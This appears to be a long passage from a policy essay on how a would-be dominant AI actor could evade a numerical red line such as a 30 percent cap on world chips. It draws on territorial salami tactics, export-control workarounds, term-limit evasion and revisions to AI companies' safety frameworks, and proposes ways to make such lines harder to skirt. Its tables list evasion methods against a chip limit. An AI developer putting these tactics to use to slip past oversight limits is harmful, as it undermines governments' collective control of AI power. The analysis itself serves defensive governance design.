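Suppose each state starts with half the territory, the whole territory is worth 1 per period, *c* is 2 and δ is 0.9. Holding all of it forever is worth 10 today. If State 2 fights, it has an even chance of winning 10 and loses 2 by going to war, so fighting is worth 3. If it instead lets State 1 take 2 percent of the territory, it keeps 48 percent, worth 0.48 this period, and can still fight in the next period. Fighting then would be worth 4.8 − 2, or 2.8, which is worth 2.52 today. The total is again 3, so State 2 is just willing to accept the loss.

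The victim faces the same choice in the next period and accepts again. After ten periods it holds 30 percent, and a war is now worth only 1 to it. Eventually it loses everything. A more patient victim loses ground more slowly, with each slice only half a percent if δ is 0.95. If war costs twice as much, each slice is twice as large.

The ending changes if territory matters less for winning wars. Suppose an extra percentage point of land raises a state's chance of victory by only half a point. State 2 then still has a 30 percent chance of winning when it is down to its last tenth of the territory. Fighting would be worth 3 − 2 = 1 to State 2, the same as keeping that tenth forever, so the slicing stops there. If fighting reduced State 2's payoff by only 0.5 instead of 2, the slicing would stop when State 1 had 60 percent. But if extra land adds more than proportionally to a state's strength,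 the side favored by the starting division eliminates the other, or nearly does.

An aspirant whose chips speed up its own research would be closer to this last case, because each gain makes the next one easier. Fearon suggests that firms may bargain over market shares this way, because a firm with a larger share does better in a price war. The model has only two players, though, and both know everything about each other. A victim that could call on eight other holders would have a better chance than its share alone would give it.

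The model has two exceptions. First, slicing works only if the slices can be very thin. If the smallest step is large, a patient victim may fight rather than concede it, so the division either freezes or leads to war. Second, a small gain, such as the far bank of a river, can lead to war if it brings a sudden jump in strength. A line is therefore easiest to defend where the aspirant can't cross it gradually. Some parts of an AI build-out come in large pieces, such as a new gigawatt data center, while an aspirant can add chips to existing ones a few racks at a time.

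### How states take territory

Governments seldom take land by demanding it. *Is the Fait Accompli the Primary Challenge for Deterrence* (Altman 2018) compares their options to those of an armed robber facing a rich man holding a wallet. The robber can shoot the man, threaten him until he hands the wallet over, or grab it and bet that the man won't attack someone with a gun to get it back. The third option is a fait accompli, a limited gain taken without permission in the hope that the loser will give way.

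*By Fait Accompli* (Hakse, 2019) reports Altman's count of 112 land grabs of this kind between 1918 and 2016, compared with only 13 cases in which a state's threats made another hand over territory. An earlier count, which ended in 2007, included 88 land grabs, 27 of which led to war.

Small, remote targets are safer still to seize. Altman lists 36 seizures of islands since 1918, and only one, Argentina's of the Falklands in 1982, led to war. In the century up to 2018, no third party fired a shot to defend the victim. This is discouraging for a joint response, which consists mostly of third parties. However, governments can do a lot without shooting, and few of them cared much about these islands.

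Altman's book *Taking Territory* argues that large conquests have waned since 1945 while small, targeted seizures have persisted, according to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026). True slicing, in which a state repeatedly takes land from the same neighbor in peacetime, is rarer than its fame suggests. Only a handful of states have done it since 1918, among them Germany in the 1930s. An aspirant to AI dominance may likewise be more likely to take one well-chosen step than a long series of tiny ones.

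These figures cover only lines that states challenged. They leave out lines that deterred every challenger, so they can't show how often lines work. They do suggest that challengers favor gray areas, meaning ambiguous stretches of border or islands awkwardly placed between two countries. Altman (2015), in *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis*, found that two thirds of the land grabs since 1918 targeted such places, which surely make up much less than two thirds of the world's land.

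The Berlin crisis of 1948 shows that both sides in a standoff can work around each other without crossing the line against open attack. Soviet forces blocked the roads and railways into West Berlin without firing on anyone. The Western powers flew supplies in, which the Soviets could have stopped only by shooting down aircraft.

Altman identifies four weaknesses a red line can have. The table applies them to a rule that no holder may control more than 30 percent of the world's advanced chips.

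| Weakness | What it means | How an aspirant could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary | Nothing marks the line off from points just past it | At 31 percent it looks much as it did at 29 |
| Imprecise | The line's location is unclear | It rents chips and denies that it "controls" them |
| Incomplete | Another route to the same end stays open | It gets more out of each chip with better algorithms |
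| Unverifiable | Others can't tell whether someone has crossed | It uses smuggled chips that nobody has counted |

Fixing one weakness in a red line tends to worsen another. A numerical threshold makes a vague line precise, but most such thresholds are arbitrary. A ban on "seeking dominance by any means" would close every route, but nobody could say exactly what it prohibited or prove a violation.

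Altman concludes that a clear declaration does not always prevent a land grab and that a tripwire, such as troops on the spot, is often the best protection against one. Reiter and Poast think small garrisons deter much less than people suppose. The two views are easier to reconcile in the case of an empty island. A few soldiers there may not be able to call in an army, but an intruder can no longer land without attacking somebody. An inspector who lives at a data center could have a similar effect, because the aspirant could not expand without deceiving him or throwing him out.

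Hakse objects, among other things, that Altman's theory treats governments as rational and united. Leaders may judge the same trespass differently, and a government may fight over land of little material value, as India did when Pakistani forces crossed into an unoccupied part of Kashmir in 1999. Russia's unmarked soldiers took Crimea in 2014 without starting a war, but a similar attempt in eastern Ukraine weeks later met armed resistance and became a war. An aspirant can't be sure how others will react to a step below the line.

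### How close an actor will go

The accuracy of the measurement affects how far below the line a careful aspirant will stop. Suppose that the aspirant gains 1 for every percentage point of chip share, and that the other holders will make it lose 100 if its measured share reaches the line. The measured share can be too high or too low, and its errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of σ percentage points.

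The aspirant will grow until one more point would raise its expected loss by 1. If *L* is the loss, it stops below the line by

distance = σ √(2 ln(*L* / (σ√(2π))))

With an error of 2 points and a loss of 100, the aspirant stays 4.9 points below the line. If auditors reduce the error to half a point, it moves closer, to 1.5 points below.

| Typical error | Loss the aspirant expects at the line | Distance it keeps | Chance that one count wrongly puts it over |
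|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 100 | 4.9 points | 0.7% |
| 0.5 points | 100 | 1.5 points | 0.15% |
| 2 points | 20 | 3.3 points | 4.8% |

A more accurate count lets the aspirant stop closer to the line, but the parties could offset this by lowering the line by 3.4 points. The aspirant would then stop in the same place, and false alarms would be about a fifth as common. Counting more often also helps, since with four independent counts a year, each with an error of 2 points, the aspirant would stay about 5.9 points below the line instead of 4.9.

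The last row shows an aspirant that sees only a one in five chance that the others will respond. It moves closer to the line and takes a bigger risk of crossing by accident. It may also cross openly, because if it could get about 16 points past the line, the gain would outweigh the expected loss of 20. An aspirant that stays just below a line at least expects a heavy loss from crossing it.

It also matters who sees the count. If the other holders measure in secret and trust the aspirant to stay well below the line, they will reasonably attribute a reading over the line to error and do nothing. An aspirant that expects this has no reason to stay well below. If the parties instead publish the count and agree beforehand that any reading over the line triggers the response, whatever its suspected cause, the aspirant has to allow for measurement error. The parties will sometimes penalize a holder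 that was below the line, as the last column of the table shows.

### Deficits and acquisitions

Governments bound by a numerical limit tend to cluster near it. The Maastricht Treaty of 1992 set a limit of 3 percent of gross domestic product on the yearly budget deficits of EU members. In *Bunching at 3 Percent* (2018), the economists Francesca Caselli and Philippe Wingender compared the deficits governments ran with an estimate of what they would have run without the rule. They found more deficits near 3 percent than expected, and fewer large deficits and surpluses.

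The limit seems to have restrained the governments that borrowed most, while those that had been in surplus moved closer to it. A 30 percent limit on a company's share of chips might likewise lead a company with 15 percent to see 29 percent as acceptable. The chip limit would still be worth having if a 29 percent share were safe.

A reported number near the line may also be wrong. Greece qualified for the euro with a reported 1999 deficit comfortably below the limit. A revision in 2004 put the deficit at 3.4 percent, above the limit, but Greece had already been using the euro for years and the other members could not easily reverse its admission.

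Companies appear to keep some acquisitions just below the value that triggers antitrust review. In the United States, the parties to a deal above a certain value ($126.4 million in 2025) generally have to notify the antitrust authorities and wait before completing it. *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition* (John Kepler, Vic Naiker and Christopher Stewart, 2023) found about 40 percent more deals than expected just below the threshold. These deals tended to have contract terms that gave the parties more room to assign a low value. Afterwards, profit margins and prices rose at both the acquirers and their competitors, which suggests that some of the deals reduced competition.

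For every 100 deals normally expected in that range, there were about 140. Roughly 40 of those were there because of the threshold, but a deal's value doesn't show which ones. An agreement on AI would face a harder version of this problem, because ten holders are far too few for a statistical test. A company with 29 percent of the world's chips might be avoiding a 30 percent limit, or it might just be that size.

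### Chips made to fit the rules

Export controls on AI chips are the closest precedent for an AI tripwire. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of chips that exceeded two limits at once, one on processing power and one of 600 gigabytes a second on how fast a chip exchanges data with others. The following month Nvidia was offering China the A800, which had the same processing power as its restricted A100 but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second. Nvidia later made a similar version of its stronger H100, called the H800.

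These chips were legal and powerful enough to train advanced AI models. The Chinese company DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s to train the base model for the one that surprised American officials in January 2025.

In October 2023 the US government dropped data speed from its export test, so chipmakers could no longer avoid the controls by slowing a chip's connections. It also began to limit processing power relative to a chip's area, to stop buyers from combining many small chips. Nvidia responded with the H20, which scored 2,368 on the government's scale of processing power, just under one of the new limits of 2,400. The H20 was much weaker at training models, but its memory was faster than the H100's, which made it well suited to running finished ones.

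Gina Raimondo, then the commerce secretary, warned in December 2023 that if a company redesigned a chip around the limit to let China do AI, she would restrict it the very next day. Nvidia's H20 was on sale for more than a year before the government required a license in April 2025. That July the government said it would let sales resume, and in December President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which is far more powerful.

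Nvidia was protecting its sales, not trying to dominate anyone. But the company took about a month to offer a chip that complied with the first rule, and the government took about a year to change the rule. An aspirant that adapted this quickly would spend most of its time legally below a line that no longer served its purpose. The first rule also let Nvidia choose whether to give up processing power or data speed. It gave up data speed, which was the smaller loss, and an aspirant would choose in the same way.

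### Iran's enriched uranium

*Thin Red Lines* (Guzansky, 2013) describes a red line as usually defensive, a way to keep an enemy from taking a step it has planned. If the enemy stops short of the line and doesn't take that step, the line has worked.

In September 2012 Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, held up a cartoon of a bomb at the United Nations and drew a red line near the top. He said the world had to stop Iran before it had enough medium-enriched uranium for a first weapon. Analysts took this to mean roughly 240 to 250 kilograms of uranium gas enriched to 20 percent, enough for one bomb if Iran enriched it further.

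The International Atomic Energy Agency reported that Iran had about 135 kilograms of uranium gas enriched to 20 percent in November 2012. The stock rose by 32 kilograms in the next quarter, then by 15, 4 and 10 in the following three, reaching 196 in November 2013. By then Iran had produced about 410 kilograms in total but had turned much of it into a solid form for reactor fuel. That month it agreed with six powers to stop enriching to 20 percent and to dilute or convert the remaining gas.

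The line appears to have worked, though Iran may have had its own reasons for the conversion, since it had a research reactor that needed fuel. The line also didn't cover centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Between August 2012 and November 2013, Iran went from about 11,500 installed centrifuges to about 19,000. With more machines, it could have turned the same stock of gas into material for a bomb faster, leaving other countries less time to react.

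Lebovic (2016), in *Red Lines and Green Lights*, asks whether holding Iran back meant freezing its nuclear progress or could, in some circumstances, mean allowing more of it. Governments that draw a red line have to answer this question, because others can easily read a ban on one act as permission for everything short of it. The United States kept its own red lines on Iran vaguer than Israel's. The Carnegie Endowment (2012) thought some ambiguity was to be expected while Washington looked for a diplomatic solution. It worried more that the administration had called certain Iranian acts intolerable and then had not responded to them, at least in public.

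Whether the limit has worked on an aspirant at 29 percent depends on how quickly that aspirant could do harm from there. The limit is working as the others intended if the aspirant would need two years of visible construction to become dangerous, but it has achieved very little if the aspirant could become dangerous within a month by moving its chips from customers to research.

### Making a line harder to skirt

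The simplest remedy is a safety margin. If the holders believe that danger begins at 35 percent, they can set the limit at 30, and an aspirant that faces accurate counts will stop at about 28.5. But everyone can then see that 31 percent is not yet dangerous. Drivers who know that the police tolerate a few miles an hour over the speed limit treat the higher figure as the real one. An aspirant could likewise argue that the real limit is 35, and holders who want to avoid the expense of a boycott would gladly agree. A margin works better if the parties never publish the higher number, though they will probably have argued about it while setting the lower one.

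Using several indicators makes a red line harder to evade. Suppose an agreement tracks chips, electricity and the pace of research, and each indicator gives a false alarm in 2 percent of years, independently of the others. If any one indicator is enough to trigger a response, false alarms will occur in about 6 percent of years. If all three are required, false alarms practically disappear, but the aspirant can avoid a response by holding back on whichever indicator matters least to it, as Nvidia did with data speed. If two of the three are required, false alarms will occur in about 0.1 percent of years, and the aspirant would have to hold back on two indicators.

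The drawback is that people no longer have one obvious thing to watch for, like the crossroads in Schelling's example. A body that publishes a single yes or no each quarter on whether the line has been crossed would restore most of the clarity, if the holders trust its calculations.

An aspirant can also divide its holdings among companies that look separate. Counting related companies together would address this, but someone has to decide which ones are related. Suppose an aspirant has 24 percent of the world's chips and owns 49 percent of each of two firms that have 8 percent apiece. Counting both firms as related would raise its total from 24 to 40 percent.

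| Counting rule | Aspirant's share |
|---|---|
| Count only firms in which it owns at least half | 24% |
| Count each firm's chips in proportion to ownership | 31.8% |
| Count all the chips of any firm in which it owns a quarter or more | 40% |

Depending on the ownership rule, the same facts put the aspirant well below a 30 percent limit, slightly above it or far above it. The half-ownership rule is the easiest to apply, but an aspirant can avoid it by owning 49 percent of a company. A lower ownership threshold catches more arrangements, but it would count one firm's chips toward several owners. None of these rules covers control by contract, where a developer rents nearly all of a company's chips without owning a share in it.

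Governments can find such rules hard to keep. In September 2025 the United States extended its export blacklist to companies at least half owned by those already listed, but it suspended the change in November as part of a trade truce with China.

The EU's Digital Markets Act has an anti-avoidance clause that forbids companies from splitting up their services to stay below the act's user thresholds. The European Commission can still name a company that does so anyway a gatekeeper. In 2023, Apple argued that Safari was three different browsers, one each for its phones, tablets and computers, and that only the phone version met the thresholds. The Commission noted that Apple had advertised Safari with the slogan "Same Safari. Different device." and counted the three as one browser.

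The act also lets the Commission designate a service that falls below the numerical thresholds if it is important enough. Apple's iPad operating system had eleven times the required number of business users but slightly too few ordinary users. The Commission designated it in April 2024, almost eight months after opening an investigation. That delay is tolerable for a tablet operating system, but a fast-growing aspirant to AI dominance would gain a great deal in the same time.

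A clause of this kind may also be less effective than intended. The American merger rules have long required companies to disregard any device used to avoid notification, yet Kepler and colleagues still found the excess of deals below the threshold. It is fairly easy to prove that a company split a deal in two, but much harder to prove that it agreed on a slightly lower price to avoid notification.

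An anti-avoidance clause makes a rule less clear by turning part of it back into a standard, because somebody must judge why a company arranged its affairs as it did. The Commission can make that judgment about Apple, but nobody could make it about the United States and China. The two countries could instead ignore any transfer of chips in the year before a count, whatever the reason for it. That rule would be unfair to a few honest sellers, but everyone could apply it.

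Keeping some criteria secret is another way to stop people from steering around them. *Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision* (Florian Ederer, Richard Holden and Margaret Meyer, 2018) models an employee who has two tasks and knows which is easier for him, and an employer who wants effort on both. If the employee knows how much each task counts toward his pay, he can concentrate on the one that suits him. If he is unsure of the weights, he divides his effort more evenly but bears more risk.

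The same idea applies to a holder that could gain 10 by exceeding a safe level of either chips or customers, but would lose 100 if inspectors caught it. If it knows inspectors will check only chips, it exceeds the safe level of customers and gains 10. If inspectors are equally likely to check either one, exceeding one of the levels would lose it 40 on average, so it stays below both.

However, two of the conditions that favor secrecy in Ederer and colleagues' model probably don't apply to a holder making a bid for dominance. Secrecy works best when the employee has little preference between tasks and strongly dislikes risk. Such a holder may greatly prefer one route, and is probably more willing than most to take risks.

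Secret criteria also weaken the tripwire, since the other holders cannot recognize a crossing if they don't know what counts as one. They could instead publish every measure and its limit, then draw lots in public each quarter to decide which measure the inspectors will audit. The aspirant would not know in advance where to hide its growth, and the other holders would all see the draw and the result. This keeps most of the benefit of secrecy, but a crossing could go unnoticed in a quarter when the draw picked a different measure.

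Holders can also make growth below the line less rewarding. *Legal Deterrence by Denial* (2025) recommends this approach against states that harm their neighbors while staying within international law's fairly clear limits on armed force. It argues that legal responses should deter by denial, keeping an aggressor from getting what it wants instead of relying on punishment afterwards. Governments could apply this to AI by keeping a second supplier ready for every important service, so that each extra point of market share gives the aspirant less power over them. In the measurement example, cutting the gain from each point to a quarter of its original size only moves the aspirant from 4.9 to 5.9 points below the line. But it also makes every point the aspirant already has less valuable, and the line stays as easy to recognize as before.

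## Changing the line or its meaning

An aspirant that has grown right up to a line can try to get it moved. The other holders can't prevent this by banning all changes, because advances in technology would soon make a fixed line useless.

Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, requires the European Commission to amend the training-compute threshold of 10^25 operations as technology develops. The Commission can do this without a new law by issuing a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, objects within three months (or six, if either asks for more time).

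As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have used this power. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported in February that an internal note listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test for EU's AI Act* (2026) reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. The threshold reflected the technology of late 2023, and tens of models were about to cross it.

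Whether the threshold should rise or fall depends on what it is for. Suppose that the compute in the largest training runs and the efficiency of algorithms each triple every year, as in Anthropic's example of normal progress. After three years, a developer could match a 2023 model trained with 10^25 operations using a twenty-seventh of the compute, or about 3.7 × 10^23 operations. The threshold would have to fall that far to keep covering models of the same ability. But the largest runs would be 27 times bigger, so the threshold would have to rise to 2.7 × 10^26 to keep covering only the leaders. These two thresholds differ by a factor of more than 700.

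A company that wants a higher threshold can therefore give a respectable reason for it. An aspirant that wanted a higher limit on its chips could do the same, and its reason would sometimes be correct.

### How presidents outlast their term limits

Presidential term limits offer the best evidence of what happens when a powerful actor reaches a public line. *On the Evasion of Executive Term Limits* (Ginsburg, Melton and Elkins, 2011) describes these limits as precommitments, by which a country restricts its own later freedom to keep a popular leader.

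*The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* (Versteeg, Horley and colleagues, 2020) examines 234 occasions since 2000, in 106 countries, when a president's final term was due to expire. About a third of the presidents who reached the end of their terms tried to stay in power, as did about half of those outside the strongest democracies.

They all used some legal method, whereas nine presidents between 1870 and 1993 had ignored the constitution. The table shows how often each method worked and how an aspirant might use a similar one against a rule that no holder may control more than 30 percent of the world's advanced chips.

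| Main method | Attempts | Successes | Equivalent for a chip limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amend the constitution | 40 | 25 | Raise the limit to 40 percent |
| Write a new constitution and start counting terms again | 5 | 5 | Sign a new agreement that exempts existing chips |
| Get a court to reinterpret the limit | 6 | 5 | Get a ruling that rented chips don't count |
| Install a successor whom the president controls | 6 | 2 | Move chips to a friendly company |
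| Delay the election | 3 | 3 | Postpone the count because of an emergency |

Openly breaking a term limit would give a president's opponents a clear signal to resist, much as canceling an election does in Fearon's account. Changing the limit first leaves them arguing about whether he has done anything illegal. This can happen even when the rule is very clear. Burundi's constitution allowed two terms, but President Pierre Nkurunziza persuaded the Constitutional Court that his first term didn't count.

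Popular resistance stopped most of the attempts that failed. In Burkina Faso and Paraguay, protesters set fire to their legislatures. Only Colombia's court halted an attempt, when President Álvaro Uribe sought a third term in 2010. Niger's court tried to stop the president but failed, and soldiers later overthrew him. In 30 percent of the successful attempts, a court helped the president stay in office.

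Amendments failed in 15 of 40 attempts, while new constitutions, court rulings and delayed elections failed in only one of 14. Versteeg and colleagues point out that an amendment is highly visible and gives the opposition something to mobilize around. Anyone seeking AI dominance would have the same reason to prefer a technical ruling on rented chips to a public vote on the limit.

The success rates partly reflect which presidents chose each method, though. The strongest presidents probably asked for the most, which would help explain why all 16 who tried to abolish term limits by amendment succeeded, while 11 of the 15 who asked for an extra term failed. Presidents who used the courts often controlled them already.

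A president can also loosen a limit in stages. The peace deal that ended Tajikistan's civil war in 1997 led to a limit of one seven-year term, partly to give Islamist politicians a chance at the presidency. President Emomali Rahmon loosened the limit through a referendum in 2003 and later escaped it altogether. Such salami tactics against the rule itself also work when the rule limits the running total, because each amendment resets the total that others will tolerate.

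A limit may hold better if its effects are temporary. Dixon and Landau (2020) argue in *Constitutional End Games* that would-be authoritarian presidents are more likely to obey a term limit if they can hope to return to office after a break. The break also gives other political forces time to grow stronger. An AI agreement could similarly restore a holder's chip deliveries once it had stayed below the limit for a year, which would give it less reason to dispute the limit's meaning. But a year without deliveries would do less to weaken an aspirant that kept its models and research staff.

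### Revisions to safety frameworks

Anthropic published nine versions of its safety framework between September 2023 and July 2026, and recorded its reasons for many of the changes. Some of the changes fixed real problems. The first version required tests every three months, and in 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round three days late. It then extended the interval to six months because, it said, the shorter interval had led to rushed work. That reason is sensible, but a company could also give it to escape a rule it had just broken.

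The revision of May 14, 2025 came when more was at stake. Anthropic was about to release Claude Opus 4 and could not rule out that the model would give significant help with weapons of mass destruction, so it was preparing to apply a stricter security standard for the first time. The revision, made eight days before the release, reduced the range of insiders the standard had to protect against. The earlier wording had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The new wording excluded all sophisticated insiders and any insider whom a state had compromised.

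Anthropic argued that the main danger was many people getting unrestricted access to the model, and that this was more likely to happen through a trick that defeated its safeguards than through theft. Only a few employees could steal the model, so protecting against them would not reduce the risk much.

The argument is reasonable for weapons advice from a criminal's chatbot. It is weaker for a bid for dominance, where one insider with a copy of the model could matter a great deal. The timing is also open to criticism, whatever the motive, because a company that is allowed to narrow a standard days before it applies can always meet it.

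Version 3.0, in February 2026, made a larger change by dropping a promise to pause. GovAI explains that under the original policy, Anthropic had committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of ability. PC Gamer quotes the old promise to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" in that situation. Two weeks before the new version came out, Anthropic had judged that Claude Opus 4.6 was still below its threshold for automated research.

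Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Firstpost reports that the company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. The same risk of acting alone discourages a single government from starting a boycott, and Anthropic had no joint agreement to rely on either.

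In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reported that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some no longer valued such commitments from AI companies. In a second essay, Mowshowitz wrote that many people had relied on the old promises when making important decisions. Changing a tripwire could hurt governments in the same way. If a government put off building its own safeguards because it trusted a 30 percent limit, it could not recover the lost years when the limit rose to 40 percent.

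Two later revisions concerned the threshold for automated research, which Anthropic would meet if AI doubled the pace of progress. In April 2026 the company clarified that it meant the pace at which AI systems improve, not the productivity of its researchers. Anthropic wrote on its website that this didn't significantly change the policy's substance, but acknowledged "some substantive changes" in the policy's changelog.

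The choice between these two readings matters because, on the productivity reading, Anthropic would probably have crossed the threshold well before it announced that it had. In informal polls in October, according to Brinsa, staff estimated on average that Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

In July Anthropic also settled that the threshold compares the pace of progress with the earlier pace, not with what the pace would be without AI's help. Suppose a company's models used to gain 10 points a year on some index and still do, but would now gain only 5 without AI's help. AI has doubled the pace compared with what it would have been, but the company has not met the threshold because its models are improving no faster than before. Anthropic reasoned that such a trend might continue instead of accelerating,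 and it admitted that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize". Other holders might well accept this definition, since they care more about a rival's overall pace than the reason for it.

The July wording took effect one week before the date by which METR later judged that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the threshold. Brinsa notes that METR would not have been surprised if the company's true speed-up was closer to 1.3 or 3 than to 2. When the evidence is that uncertain, a small change in wording can decide whether the threshold counts as crossed.

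There is also evidence of good faith. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, listed the revised thresholds among the changes since the previous report. The revisions also did not prevent the company from announcing in November that it had met the threshold. On November 30, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company had stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up.

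When Anthropic dropped its general duty to pause, it kept the right to do so. The other holders could not have based their plans on a pause that the company was free to skip. A developer that stops general release of a model can also still use it internally.

OpenAI's revision of April 2025 instead added a clause allowing the company to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. Before doing so, OpenAI promised, it would confirm that the risks had really changed and announce the adjustment publicly. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The company had warned in February that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, and in July it began treating a new product, ChatGPT Agent, as though the product had reached that threshold.

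Such a clause exists because one company's restraint prevents little harm if a rival offers the same dangerous ability to everyone. The objection is that it gives the least careful developer influence over the others' safeguards. If a second company adjusts its safeguards in response to the first, a third can cite both. Anthropic has adopted a promise that works in the other direction. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can make a strong case for its safety, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay its own models until it can. Both the clause and the promise depend on judging what rivals are doing. One careless rival could lead OpenAI to adjust its safeguards, and would release Anthropic from its promise to match the others.

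### The Microsoft-OpenAI clause

Microsoft and OpenAI once made a great deal of money depend on a threshold that neither could define well. Their partnership began in 2019, when OpenAI agreed to license some of its "pre-AGI" technologies to Microsoft. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI's charter defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Once OpenAI's board decided that the company had reached AGI, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the new technology.

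This gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to dispute it. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces how the companies changed the test. In 2023 they agreed that OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. The public learned of this in December 2024 from a report in The Information.

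A profit figure is easier to check than a comparison with human workers, but it doesn't measure how capable a system is. OpenAI could have earned $100 billion from a popular product that was worse than people at most jobs. It could also have built a system better than people at nearly everything and kept it for its own research. The test was supposed to depend on what the systems could earn, so people could have disputed whether a system that nobody was selling met it.

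In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that OpenAI would still make the declaration, but a panel of independent experts would have to verify it. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified the declaration or until the end of 2030, whichever came first. In February 2026 the companies said that the definition and the process had not changed.

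Microsoft and OpenAI dropped the clause two months later. Microsoft (2026) announced that it would keep a license to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, though no longer an exclusive one. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison took those words to mean that the clause no longer applied, and The Decoder reported the same. OpenAI had never declared AGI, so the panel had nothing to verify during its six-month role. The dates and the payment cap remain in place as of late 2026.

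Dates suited Microsoft and OpenAI because they mostly needed to divide money, which didn't require knowing what OpenAI's systems would be able to do. Holders facing an aspirant can't replace their line with a date, because their response has to depend on what the aspirant does. They can still learn from how easily the clause disappeared, since the two companies were the only parties and needed nobody else's consent. If an AI tripwire depended on the United States and China alone, they could abandon it just as quickly in exchange for a trade deal, and every smaller country that relied on it would lose its protection.

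### Rules for changing a line

An outside custodian could decide what the line means and whether a proposed change is allowed. Courts have a discouraging record on term limits, because the presidents who wanted a favorable ruling had often appointed the judges. Staggered appointments would help. If a body had nine members and replaced one a year, an aspirant that controlled every new appointment would need five years to get a majority. Even then, the custodian could not enforce its rulings. In Niger, the president overrode a court that ruled against him.

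Requiring a supermajority to change the line makes it harder for an aspirant to loosen it, but easier to block a change that would tighten it. The table shows how many allies an aspirant would need among ten holders with one vote each.

| Votes needed for any change | Allies needed to loosen the line | Allies needed to block a tightening |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5 | 4 |
| 8 | 7 | 2 |
| 10 | 9 | 0 |

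If every change had to be unanimous, an aspirant alone could keep an outdated line in place. The agreement could instead require eight votes to loosen the line and six to tighten it. But an aspirant with enough support can win any vote. Rwanda's constitution required three quarters of each chamber of parliament and a majority in a referendum to change its term limits. In 2015 President Paul Kagame's supporters easily won all three votes, and he can now stay in office until 2034. Governments that depend on an aspirant's models might also vote to loosen the line.

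Some changes loosen the line without changing the number. In the earlier example of a firm that partly owned two others, switching ownership rules would cut its counted share of the world's chips from 40 percent to 24, putting it below the unchanged limit of 30. The custodian could recalculate every holder's share under the proposed definition and treat the change as loosening if any holder near or above the line would gain room to grow.

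A notice period forces an aspirant to reveal its plans early. Suppose a looser limit can take effect only six months after it is proposed. An aspirant that gains one percentage point a month and doesn't want to stop at 30 percent needs the proposal made by the time it reaches 24 percent. If it gains three points a month, it needs the proposal made by 12 percent, when the others still have plenty of time to ask why it wants a higher limit. Anthropic's policy has no such period, since the company only has to publish a new version by the day it takes effect.

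Applying the same delay to tighter limits would do harm. The American government took about a year to close the gap in its chip controls that Nvidia had used, and six months' notice would have extended that to about eighteen months. A holder put over the line by a new limit would need some time to get back under it, but it could stop buying chips immediately.

While the parties negotiate a change, the old line should stay in force. If they suspended it during talks, an aspirant could keep growing by prolonging them. An expiry date creates a similar danger. Britain, France and Germany would have lost the power to restore sanctions on Iran if they had missed the October 2025 deadline. If a line lasts until the parties replace it, an aspirant gains nothing from a deadlock, unless the old line has become too weak to restrain it.

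Barring an actor close to the line from proposing changes would achieve less, because someone else can propose them. Kagame did not ask for another term while parliament was changing the constitution. About 3.6 million Rwandans signed petitions for the change, and he agreed to another term only after it had passed. Six of the sixty attempts that Versteeg and colleagues studied would have benefited a past or future president instead of the one in office.

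A better rule would limit who benefits from a change. Under the US Constitution, a change in the pay of members of Congress can't take effect until after the next House election. An AI agreement could likewise apply the old limit for two more years to any holder that was within five points of it when someone proposed the change. Everyone would have to remember two limits during that time, so the line would be a little harder to recognize. The governments of the largest holders might also refuse to sign, since the rule would apply to them first.

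All these protections make a line harder to change when it is out of date. An obsolete line is dangerous because the others will probably ignore a crossing that no longer seems to matter, which gives them less reason to expect a response to the next one. The EU's threshold shows that even a fairly easy procedure for changing a line may go unused.

The parties can reduce the need for changes by choosing a line that adjusts automatically, such as a share of the world's AI compute. Suppose that at the start of 2026 they had set a fixed limit of 3 million H100-equivalents, a fifth of the estimated world total. If that total grew 2.6-fold a year, the limit would be less than 8 percent of it after one year and about 3 percent after two. The parties would have to keep raising the limit, and the aspirant would get a chance to influence it each time. They would not have to revise a limit of 20 percent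 to keep up with growth, but they would still have to revise it if developers found a way to do without most of their chips.

For a surprise of that kind, the agreement could let six of the ten holders tighten the line at once. The change would lapse after six months unless eight holders confirmed it. Rivals might misuse this power by setting the limit just below a competitor's current share. To discourage this, the agreement could postpone any boycott until eight holders had confirmed the tighter limit, and until then require the competitor only to stop adding chips.
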